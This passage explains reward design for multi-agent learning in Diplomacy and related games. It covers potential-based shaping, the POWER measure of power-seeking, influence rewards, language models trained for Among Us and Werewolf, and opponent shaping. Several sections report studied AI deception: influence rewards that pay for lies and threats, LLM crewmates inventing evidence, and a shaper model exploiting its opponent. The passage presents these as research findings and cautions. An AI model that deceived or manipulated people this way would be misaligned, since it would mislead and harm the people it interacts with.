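If the potential of every final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The program can't change the starting position, so it can't change this total either.

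For example, suppose the potential is the number of centres a player holds, and ignore discounting. A player who grows from 3 centres to 7, then to 10, receives +4 and +3, then −10 when the game ends, for a total of −3. A player who falls from 3 to 0 receives −3 and then nothing, for the same total. Both players get early feedback, but holding more territory doesn't increase their total from this reward.

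The final −10 is easy to leave out, but without it the player keeps the reward for the centres it holds at the end. With a similar deduction in the Civilization example, the program would lose its whole score when the game ended, and stalling would no longer earn anything extra.

The discount factor in the shaping reward also has to match the learning algorithm's. With a plain difference, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the program receives an additional $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the potential is the number of centres, this adds 0.01 points per centre per step. *SAT-MARL* (2020), which trains several agents to respect a specification, used 1.0 in the shaping reward and 0.95 in most of its learning runs. The researchers acknowledged that this voids the guarantee, but found the practical effect negligible in their case.

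### What the guarantee covers with several players

Ng and colleagues proved their result for a single learning agent. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended it to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Lu and colleagues proved a version in which every player $i$ can have its own potential $\Phi_i$, provided all final states have a potential of zero. The shaped game then has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

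Their proof shows that shaping lowers the value of every choice available to player $i$ in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi_i(s)$, whatever the other players do. Shaping therefore gives no player a reason to change policy if none had one before. Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any shaping reward of another form there may be some game whose equilibria it changes, though not necessarily Diplomacy.

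The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the ten-year Welfare Diplomacy example, disarming in the first Winter and disarming in the last are both equilibria, with or without shaping. A potential based on territory might lead the players into early fights over centres, after which they might settle on disarming late. The guarantee would still hold, but everyone would be nine points worse off than if they had disarmed in the first Winter.

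In theory, shaping affects only how an agent explores, according to *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, which tests the method in simulated robot soccer. But exploration can determine the outcome when there are several equilibria. According to *SAT-MARL*, shaping can raise or lower the performance of a group of agents, depending on the situation and the potential. Shaping also doesn't prevent coordinated deviations. Two players who could profit by switching together in Hughes and colleagues' Matching game could still do so after shaping, because all their payoffs would shift by constants.

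These early proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) set out to remove this limitation in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Researchers still use the method. *MARS-RA* (2026), for example, scores each agent's contribution to its team and turns the scores into potentials, which change during training. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to argue that these potentials do not change the equilibria.

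A designer still has to choose a potential. Klassen notes that the ideal one is $V^*$, the value under the best policy, because the shaped game then has a value of zero everywhere and is easy to learn. A count of centres is a crude estimate of that value, since ten centres next to a reliable ally are worth more than ten between two enemies. Voting power or an estimate learned from human games might be more accurate. All three are safer as potentials than as rewards, because a bad potential may slow learning or lead to a worse equilibrium but doesn't change what each player is trying to maximise.

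A program that receives no shaping reward also has to estimate what an unfinished position is worth. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players make binding commitments one deal at a time and receive rewards only at the end. Some goals give a reward in proportion to the commitments made, and others give nothing until every commitment is in place. The paper compares three simple ways of valuing a partial set of commitments. The first counts only the reward the set would earn immediately. The second assumes that the player will achieve all its favourable goals anyway, which makes the player wary of deals with a downside. The third assumes that other players may complete harmful goals when they have reason to, so it puts more weight on securing gains early. None of the methods tested was best in every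 type of game.

### DipNet's reward in full

DipNet's reward, the average of a point per centre gained or lost and a share of 34 points at the end, came close to a potential-based one but left out the final repayment. The table shows the total for a player who starts with three centres, ignoring discounting. In the last column, the player also pays back one point for each centre it holds at the end, before the two parts are averaged. (Paquette and colleagues didn't try this version.)

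| Result | DipNet's reward | With final repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Wins with 18 centres | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Draws with 10 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Draws with 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Holds 10 when another player wins | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Is eliminated | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A player who grows from 3 centres to 10 but loses the game earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player who grows from 3 centres to 5 and shares in a draw also earns (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5. All the scoring rules in the previous section that reward draws would give points only to the second player.

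Winning still earns far more than anything else, so the distortion mostly affects players who don't expect to win. From the 12-10-8-4 position, D would earn 2 more points either by holding its four centres in a draw or by taking four centres from C while A went on to win. D therefore has no reason to join a coalition against A rather than attack one of the coalition's members. With the final repayment, the draw would be worth 2 points more than taking C's centres.

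For self-play, Paquette and colleagues had one network play all seven powers. They trained it with A2C, a standard method that raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Each update used the rewards from the next 15 steps and a separate estimate of the value of everything after that. They had trained this estimate on human games to predict the final reward. Self-play lasted about 20,000 updates, or a million steps.

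The skill ratings before and after self-play (28.1 and 27.4) are based on rankings of the players in each of 1,378 games, with survivors ordered by their number of centres and eliminated powers by when they went out. A program could therefore earn a good rating by collecting territory without winning. When one agent played six copies of another, the self-play agent was eliminated in 39.6% of its games and the human-trained agent in 52.1%, which also favours self-play.

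The fall in effective support from 10.2% to 5.3% can be compared with results from the human games, where about 14% of people's support orders went to other powers whether or not they could exchange private messages. With private messages, 23.6% of those orders were effective, compared with 7.7% without any messages. Talking apparently helped people choose which attacks to support, without making them offer support more often.

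A high rate of support for other powers can even be a sign of poor play. A version of the network that received no information about the board gave 12.1% of its support orders to other powers, more than either full version, but only 0.62% of those were effective.

The study did not isolate the cause of the fall to 5.3%, because self-play changed the reward, the learning method and the opponents all at once. The territorial reward may have contributed, since it credits the player who takes a centre and gives nothing to the player whose support made that possible. But a helper can gain later if the favour is returned, and the final half of the reward might have encouraged that. Separating these explanations would require training the same network with only the final score, and again with the final repayment added, and counting effective support in each case.

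### Power as options

A program could also receive a reward for keeping its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

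Calculating it involves drawing reward functions $R$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$ and finding, for each one, the return that the best policy for $R$ would earn from state $s$. The reward for $s$ itself is subtracted, since the agent is already there, and the results are averaged over all the draws. The fraction in front converts this average from a total into an amount per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can move immediately to the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, and with three states to choose from it can expect 3/4. Elimination in Diplomacy is like being stuck in a single state, because an eliminated player can no longer affect the game.

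Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The proof uses symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right contains a copy of everything on the left plus something more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives another that makes right better. So going right is optimal for at least half of the reward functions in each group related by such swaps.

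The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments with a single agent. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power takes power away from others.

A Diplomacy agent also has one known reward, so its average success over all possible rewards may be irrelevant. D has several options at 12-10-8-4, but nearly all of them are worth zero under a victory-only reward because they don't lead to 18 centres.

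The definition needs another change for games with several players, since what one player can achieve depends on what the others do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) defines a player's power as the highest reward it could expect if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. It proves that in a constant-sum game, the players' powers add up to at least the fixed total of their rewards, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium.

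The Matching game shows why the sum can be larger. If all three players pick left, each gets 1/3 and none can do better by switching alone, so the powers add up to 1. If the third player picks right instead, the other two get 1/2 each, which is the most they can get. The third gets nothing but could have had 1/3 by picking left, so its power is 1/3. The powers now add up to 4/3 because the 1/3 that the third player lost is counted twice, as the others' gain and as what the third player could recover by switching back.

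Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that total power then increases as everybody plays worse. He suggested using each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that intuitions about power might be wrong here, since a player who makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for others to exploit. Another commenter, adamShimi, at first found the theorem obvious but came to appreciate it after realising that it holds the other players' strategies fixed. Stavrianos and Turner conjectured that one player's gain in power tends to be another's loss outside constant-sum games too, but they hadn't proved it.

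This measure has a more serious defect as a training reward. Stavrianos pointed out in the same discussion that a player's own actions do not affect its power, because the definition already assumes the player makes the best choice available. In a single-move game, a program trained on this measure would get the same reward whatever it did. In a longer game, the program could influence the measure by changing how the others played, but Stavrianos and Turner left that case for later work.

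Turner has since changed his mind about part of the framing. A note on a later copy of Stavrianos's post says it is a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals, because rewards only strengthen or weaken the behaviour that produced them. On this view, calculating optimal play shows what a reward favours, but not what a trained agent will try to do.

Rewarding options could also make alliances harder to form, because an alliance usually requires a player to give up some options. At 12-10-8-4, B and C can defeat A only if they move their units away from their common border. Each would then have fewer ways to attack the other or defend itself. A program rewarded for its options would have a reason to keep those units where they are, even if its ally had already moved.

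## Rewarding influence over other players

A Diplomacy player can often gain more by changing a neighbour's orders than by moving its own units. If players A, B, C and D have 12, 10, 8 and 4 units, D can add ten units to a war against A by persuading B to attack. Influence here means the change that a player's action or message causes in another player's behaviour. A designer can measure and reward influence, as with territory or options.

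### The counterfactual influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give agent $k$ a weighted sum of two rewards at each step, $r^k_t=\alpha e^k_t+\beta c^k_t$. Here $e^k_t$ is the reward from the game and $c^k_t$ is the agent's influence on the others:

$$c^k_t=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j_t\mid a^k_t,s^j_t)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j_t\mid \tilde a^k,s^j_t)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j_t)\Big].$$

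In this formula $a$ is an action, $\tilde a^k$ is an action that $k$ could have taken, and $s^j_t$ is what agent $j$ can see. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. It equals $\sum p\ln(p/q)$, in units called nats, and is zero when the two sets are the same. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the action that $k$ chose, and find how likely $j$ is to respond with each of its own actions.
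2. Replace $k$'s action with others it could have chosen in the same situation, and find $j$'s probabilities after each.
3. Average all these probabilities, weighting each of $k$'s possible actions by how likely it was. The result describes how $j$ would behave if it took no notice of $k$.
4. Compute the divergence between steps 1 and 3, and add it up over all the other agents.

Averaged over many games, this reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much you learn about one from seeing the other. Jaques and colleagues compare it to empowerment, which rewards a single agent when its choices make a large and predictable difference to its surroundings. The influence reward applies the same idea to an agent's effect on other players.

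They tested it in two games in which five agents collect apples, worth a point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking depletes the orchard. In both games, everybody does better if all cooperate, but each agent gains by letting the others clean or hold back from picking. The table gives the group's total score at the end of training.

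| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Apples, with a penalty for unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence that each agent estimates for itself | 392 | 588 |

The first two influence methods use the other agents' networks to find out how they would have responded. In the third, each agent trains a network to predict the others' next actions and calculates its own reward from the predictions. All three beat the apples-only reward, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The scores are for the best settings the researchers found and exclude Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Those runs have misleadingly high totals because the orchard lasts longer with one fewer picker.

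In one Cleanup run, a single agent received the influence reward and learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Agents that couldn't see the orchard could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples to pick. In a separate test, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and in none with the apples-only reward.

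The reward produced helpful behaviour, but the paper warns that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. Nothing in the formula prevents this.

### A warning, a threat and a lie

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, on the border of the German centre at Munich, and Germany would like it gone. If Germany sends a certain message, France withdraws to Paris with probability 0.9. Without the message, France withdraws with probability 0.1. Germany sends the message half the time, so France's average probability of withdrawing is 0.5. The reward for sending it is

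$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37\text{ nats}.$$

The message might be a true warning that England is about to attack Brest, which an army in Paris could help to defend. It might be a lie, if England has no such plan. Or it might be a threat that Germany will attack France unless the army leaves. The reward is 0.37 in each case because it depends only on France's probabilities and how often Germany sends the message.

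(Silence also earns 0.37, because France's probability of staying rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when no message comes. The reward is for making a difference either way.)

The reward also depends on how often Germany sends the message, which gives it a reason to lie. Suppose England threatens Brest one time in ten, and Germany warns France only then. Each warning earns 1.24 nats and each silence 0.03, for an average of about 0.15. A learning program will therefore send more warnings. If France's responses stay the same, the average peaks at 0.37 when Germany warns half the time, although four out of five of those warnings must be false. France would presumably stop believing the warnings at some point, but until then Germany earns more by sending false ones than by being honest.

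A designer can't tell the three messages apart from France's response alone. One useful test is to ask what France would do if it knew everything Germany knows. It would still withdraw after the true warning, which persuades by giving France a good reason, but not after the lie, which manipulates France by leaving it misinformed. A true warning can also fail this test if Germany leaves out that it plans to enter Burgundy as soon as the army has gone. A sincere threat passes because France knows what will happen if it stays, but unlike the warning, it makes France worse off than if Germany had left it alone. Both the test and this comparison are hard to compute, and the test requires some way of detecting lies in negotiation.

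Jaques and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't arise when influence works only through messages. In that version the listener's actions are trained on game reward alone, and it is free to ignore what it hears. It should therefore change its plans only if the message helps it. As evidence, they compared 100 training runs with different settings and found that the agents who were influenced more also collected more apples, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. (A run in which learning simply went well might raise both numbers, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.)

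The argument leaves room for frequent lying. Suppose France loses two centres by staying in Burgundy if England attacks and none if it doesn't, but always loses one by withdrawing. France should then obey Germany's warning if it is true more than half the time, so Germany can lie in almost half its warnings and keep its influence. France also does better by giving in to a credible threat than by resisting it, so a listener trained on game reward will learn to obey threats. The paper acknowledges that its result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a liar then loses influence over time, but a single successful lie can win a game of Diplomacy.

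### Changing what the reward measures

Researchers have modified the influence reward in several ways. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state instead of its next action. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) compares the receiver's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after no message. In the Burgundy example, Germany would earn 1.76 nats each time it sends the message, however often it does so, and nothing for silence. This removes the odd reward for silence but gives Germany a reason to send the message every time. Both methods still reward lies as much as warnings.

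Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, deal with harmful influence directly. They give the example of several predators chasing one prey. One predator can step aside so that a teammate reaches a better position a few moves later, or it can get in the teammate's way and spoil the chase. Both actions have a strong influence, but only the first helps. The reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}_{i,t}=\lambda\,\kappa(t)\,c_i(t),$$

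where $c_i(t)$ estimates how much agent $i$'s action changes its teammates' positions over the next several steps, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The gate $\kappa(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage, meaning how much better the game is going than the team's value estimate predicted a moment ago. When things get worse, the gate closes and influence earns little. This raised final performance over leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9% in simple simulated worlds and 10.1% in StarCraft battles.

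The gate is an improvement where a team exists, but it is rather coarse. It opens for every agent whenever the team does well, so an agent that hindered a successful chase still earns some reward. It also has no obvious equivalent in Diplomacy, where the players share no return. If the gate used Germany's own expected score, a lie that won Germany a French centre would open it. If it used the combined score of Germany and France, lying to France would be less attractive, but the two could still profit by deceiving Italy.

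A message can influence a player through its content or simply by being received, and the difference matters when rewarding influence. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) examines language models that pass each other internal states instead of text, and separates the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its content. It finds that similar overall results can come from quite different mixtures of these effects. A designer could apply the same test to Germany by replacing its message to France with one it sent in an unrelated game. If France still withdraws with probability 0.9, the influence reward has taught Germany to send messages but not to say anything in particular.

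### Rewards for moving beliefs towards the truth

In Among Us, a designer can reward only influence that brings other players closer to identifying the impostor, because the game program records who the impostor is. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their version of the game has four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms. When somebody reports a body, each player speaks twice before the vote, using at most 20 tokens (word fragments) each time. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting the impostor.

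All the players are copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and no human games are involved. Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. These answers don't affect the game, but the training uses them twice. For listening, each crewmate learns to give the true impostor a higher probability, by ordinary supervised learning. For speaking, a crewmate receives the change in the crew's total belief after its message:

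$$r^s_t=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_{k}\pi^k(q\mid\tau^k_t).$$

Here $q$ is a vote for the true impostor, $\tau^k_t$ is everything crewmate $k$ has seen and heard so far, and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 after it, the speaker earns 0.6. The impostor trains on the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it earns a reward for lowering these probabilities.

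This resembles the potential-based shaping of the previous section, with $B_t$ as the potential, except that the changes don't cancel out for each player. If the impostor talks the crew's total belief down by 0.4 and a crewmate talks it back up, that crewmate gains 0.4 even though the total is only back where it started.

The untrained model and a 7-billion-parameter version of it each won less than 20% of their games. Training on wins and completed tasks alone helped considerably, but those crewmates never became good at finding the impostor. Even when they started from a model that could identify the impostor, they soon went back to voting at random. Adding the listening objective raised the win rate a lot, and adding the speaking reward raised it a little more, to about twice that of training on game reward alone. When Sarkar and colleagues trained impostors against the crew, and the crew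 against those impostors, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to listen. Crewmates with no reward for speaking already shared their suspicions, which became useful once the others could understand them.

With the full reward, crewmates accused the impostor directly and described what they had seen, such as Green leaving the room where the body was. But sometimes they lied, often by inventing whatever evidence was most convincing. The speaking reward could encourage this. If Green is the impostor, and "I suspect Green" raises the crew's total belief in that by 0.1 while "I saw Green leave the room" raises it by 0.6, the second message earns six times as much, even if the speaker saw nothing. The researchers consider this behavior potentially dangerous outside the game, though they aren't sure whether it will persist in larger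 models, since small ones also have trouble recalling what they saw. Comparing how often crewmates invent evidence with and without the speaking reward would help show how much the reward contributes.

Some other strategies won games without any discussion. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on staying silent and voting for whoever spoke, which was the impostor. Sometimes they all waited in the starting room and either witnessed the murder or voted out whoever left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but would fail if the impostor knew about them or if one of the crewmates didn't. Keeping one crewmate out of the training fixed this, because the others then had to make sense to a player who wasn't learning the convention. Training also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, without which the discussions turned into random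 tokens.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and more games. Rewarding a model only for winning gave unstable results. In Werewolf, its win rate peaked at about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. In Avalon, where hidden traitors sabotage a team's missions, it rose from about 23% to 39%. A reward for working out who was on which side was more dependable, and one model's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. Rewards for steering other players' votes towards a strategically useful target, which for a werewolf would presumably be an innocent villager, also worked, but the gains depended more on the exact reward and setting.

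Human judges rated the trained models' play as more persuasive and socially useful. Such ratings don't necessarily reveal lies, since invented evidence can also seem persuasive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), another study of language models in Among Us, defines deception as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes.

### Shaping how others learn

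All these rewards measure what a message or move does within one game. If the other players are still learning, an agent can also influence what they learn, and so how they play in later games, which is called opponent shaping. The best-known early method, from 2018, had each agent predict its opponent's next learning step and take it into account. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way against each other learned tit-for-tat, or copying the other player's last move.

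*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests a simpler method, ShapeLLM, with two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. The copies play a two-choice game in episodes of 20 rounds, with five episodes in each trial. One copy, the opponent, learns in the ordinary way. It adjusts its play after each episode to earn more per episode, and it treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, the shaper, adjusts its play only after the whole trial, to maximise its total over all 100 rounds. Its prompt includes a count of every outcome so far in the trial, which lets it track changes in the opponent's habits. The shaper therefore has a reason to give up points in one episode if that teaches the opponent to play in a way that earns the shaper more in the next.

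In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The table shows average points per round after training. For the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and changed nothing else.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
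|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with the bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate nearly all the time while the shaper itself defected. It first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it almost to nothing. It cooperated for longer before exploiting opponents that started out less cooperative. In matching pennies, the opponent lost nearly every round because it had learned to be predictable. This result is more surprising, because matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game in which a player can guarantee an average of zero by tossing a coin.

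In the stag hunt, both players get 4 points if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hare is safer but earns less. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, but with a shaper both players always ended up hunting stag. Suppose, for illustration, that a shaper hunted stag alone for one 20-round episode and the opponent then joined in for the remaining 80 rounds. The shaper would earn 320 points in total, compared with 100 if both had hunted hare throughout.

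The same algorithm that left the opponent with 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma benefited the opponent in the stag hunt, because there the shaper's best outcome was also the opponent's best. The bonus for mutual cooperation was enough to change the prisoner's dilemma result. A more obvious fix, rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, led instead to an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected. Under that reward, the shaper gets more from cooperating whether the opponent cooperates (6 points rather than 4) or defects (4 rather than 2), so the opponent can safely exploit it.

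Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information by giving an ordinary learner a running count of outcomes within each episode. The count didn't help the learner in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the learner's advantage depended on which letters stood for the opponent's moves, and with different letters it did worse than the opponent. But the count restarted every episode, so the test doesn't separate the effect of remembering earlier episodes from the effect of the longer-term reward.

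These games have two players, two moves and no messages, and the opponents did not try to shape the other player in return. The scores also come from games played after training, so they don't show how long an opponent that kept learning would accept 0.10 a round. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains language models to reach outcomes that benefit both sides without being exploitable themselves.

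In Diplomacy, a shaper would need to play many games against the same opponents, and the opponents would need to learn from those games. Self-play training meets both conditions, but a single anonymous game against people does not. Other players could also exploit what an opponent has learned. If B taught C over many games to leave their common border undefended, A could attack C there as well.

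## Rewarding alliances

Rewards for territory or influence give a player a reason to use other players, but not necessarily to stay loyal to one of them. A designer who wants lasting partnerships could reward alliances directly, but would first have to define an alliance in terms a program can check.

### What counts as an alliance

A declaration is the easiest sign of an alliance to detect. If A and B tell each other that they are allies, a program can record it, but they give up nothing by saying so, and the rules don't require them to act as allies.

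Orders are better evidence of an alliance. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of Diplomacy games between people, treats a support order as unequivocal evidence of friendship and dates a betrayal from the first hostile act. Hostile acts are harder to identify, because the rules don't label them and all orders are simultaneous. Two armies that bounce in Burgundy may be fighting, or their owners may have arranged the bounce to keep the province empty. A count of support orders misses allies who help each other only by leaving their common border alone, and it doesn't distinguish a loyal ally from one who plans to attack next turn, since both may give support.

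Under a third, economic definition, two players have an alliance if each can expect a higher score by cooperating than by acting alone. In the three-player game of Matching, where each player picks left or right and the odd one out gets nothing, two players who coordinate against a predictable third raise their scores from 1/3 to 1/2 each. This definition is closest to what most designers want, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the alliance.

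### Estimating what an agreement is worth

*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for alliances in both messages and orders. It defines an agreement as one unit from each of two players and an order for each unit. A coalition is a set of agreements that the players honour. A player can therefore have agreements with several others in the same turn, as good Diplomacy players usually do.

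Their program first has to find the agreements. GPT-4o lists the places that two players mention in their messages. A second language model, taken from Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy with messages, then predicts each unit's orders with and without the conversation. If the predictions differ a good deal, and the orders involve a place that the players discussed, the two have probably agreed on something. On games labelled by hand, 63% of the agreements the program reported were real, and it found 48% of those that existed. GPT-4o on its own found about as many, but only 26% of its reports were right.

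The researchers then estimate how much an agreement $\alpha$ is worth to player $i$ if the partner is $j$:

$$w_i(\alpha)=V_i(\alpha)\times V^i_j(\alpha).$$

The first factor is the value of the position that $i$ can expect if both players keep the agreement. The second is $i$'s belief that $j$ will keep it. For example, an agreement that leads to a position worth 0.5 and has a 60% chance of being kept gets 0.30, while one worth 0.4 with a 90% chance gets 0.36. To judge whether both players will honour the agreement, an outside observer multiplies $w_i$ by $w_j$.

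In 140 games from the site webDiplomacy, the program detected 11,008 agreements, and the players gave the agreed orders in 8,344 of them (76%). To test the estimate, Kulkarni and colleagues ranked agreements from these games against invented alternatives with different orders for the same units. Agreements that players later honoured ranked first in 74% of cases, and those that somebody broke ranked first in 26%. Ranking by the value of the position alone did not separate the two groups. On a scale where 1 means always first, honoured agreements averaged 0.36 and broken ones 0.37.

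The detection errors make these percentages less certain than they look. A program that misses half the agreements may find mostly the explicit ones. Some of the "honoured" orders may also be moves the player would have made anyway.

To serve as a training reward, $w_i$ would also need to subtract what the player could expect without an agreement, because a player who is winning easily can expect a valuable position after almost any agreement. Suppose A expects a score of 0.40 with no agreement, 0.46 if it makes an agreement and B keeps it, and 0.34 if B breaks it. If B keeps it with probability $p$, A expects $0.34+0.12p$ from making the agreement, so it is worth making only if $p$ is above one half.

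### The alliance dilemma

To define the alliance dilemma exactly, Hughes and colleagues hold the third player's policy fixed, which leaves a two-player game between the other two. Let $R$ be what each gets if both cooperate and $P$ what each gets if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. They face a dilemma if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad\text{and either } T>R \text{ or } P>S.$$

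The first two conditions make cooperation worthwhile. The last gives players a reason not to cooperate, which is greed if $T>R$ and fear if $P>S$. In a random sample of three-player games, 54% contained an alliance dilemma, or 12% under a stricter definition.

Matching contains one based on fear. Suppose the third player picks left with probability $q$, and the other two would like to meet on the right. Working through the possibilities gives

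$$R=\tfrac13+\tfrac q6,\quad P=\tfrac12-\tfrac q6,\quad S=\tfrac{1-q}{2},\quad T=\tfrac q2.$$

If the third player always picks left, $R$ is 1/2, $P$ is 1/3, $S$ is 0 and $T$ is 1/2. Neither partner gains by picking left when the other picks right, but a partner who picks right alone gets nothing. The dilemma remains for any $q$ above one half. It disappears if the third player tosses a fair coin, since the pair then has no reason to prefer right to left.

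In another of their examples, Odd One Out, the obstacle is greed. A player who picks differently from both others takes the whole point, and if all three agree they get 1/3 each. Suppose the third player always picks left. If the other two also pick left, they get 1/3 each, and if both go right, they hand the third player the win. But either of them can take the whole point by going right alone. (They would do even better by taking turns at it, for an average of 1/2 each, but this requires the one whose turn comes second to trust the other.)

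### Gifting

To see whether learning agents can solve an alliance dilemma, Hughes and colleagues use a game called Gifting, a simple model of trade:

1. Each of three players starts with a pile of chips in its own colour.
2. On its turn, a player takes one chip of its own colour and either gives it to another player or discards it.
3. The game ends when nobody has any chips of their own colour left.
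4. The player with the most chips wins one point, and players who tie for the lead divide it.

A player has to give away or discard all its own chips, so it can win only with chips that others give it.

The dilemma is easiest to see when each player has one chip. Suppose C discards its chip. If A and B swap chips, they tie for the lead and get 1/2 each. If they also discard, all three have nothing and get 1/3 each. If A gives its chip to B and B discards its own, B gets the whole point and A gets nothing. So $T=1$, $R=1/2$, $P=1/3$ and $S=0$, which is a prisoner's dilemma with both greed and fear. With more chips, A and B could swap one at a time and stop if the other cheated, but whoever gives last still has no reason to give.

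Agents that learned independently, each from its own score, learned to discard their chips. The game finished in a three-way draw worth 1/3 to each, although any two of them could have had 1/2 each. This happened because agents act more or less at random early in training, so a gift rarely brings one in return, and it always gives a rival another chip. Discarding is the best response to such partners, and once everyone discards, no agent can gain by being the only one to give.

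### Contracts

Hughes and colleagues then gave the agents a way to make contracts. An agent proposes a contract to another by naming an action for each of them. If the two agents' proposals match, the game makes both carry out the agreed actions. These binding contracts removed the risk of giving a chip and getting nothing back, and the agents learned to find partners and exchange chips. The scoring hadn't changed, and agents got no reward for being in an alliance. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), a survey of work at DeepMind, cites the experiment as a case where agents discover and enforce alliances that independent learners miss.

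In a second version, agents could break a contract but received a reward of −1 for doing so. This should deter cheating, because cheating a partner can raise an agent's share from 1/2 to 1 at most. But the agents learned not to sign contracts at all. At first they had not learned to keep their contracts, so signing brought penalties long before any benefit. Once they stopped signing, they could no longer discover that a contract was worth keeping.

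Hughes and colleagues solved the problem by forcing agents to sign contracts during training. They call this a "trembling hand", after the game theorists' term for a player who sometimes makes a move by mistake. An agent that has to sign can avoid the penalty by doing what the contract requires, and it then learns what the exchange is worth. Even a penalty large enough to deter broken promises can therefore fail if agents can avoid it by promising nothing.

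Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove more generally that if players can see the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one without empty threats) is socially optimal, meaning it maximizes the players' total reward. They also find that agents have difficulty learning with contracts in practice, and design a separate training method to address this.

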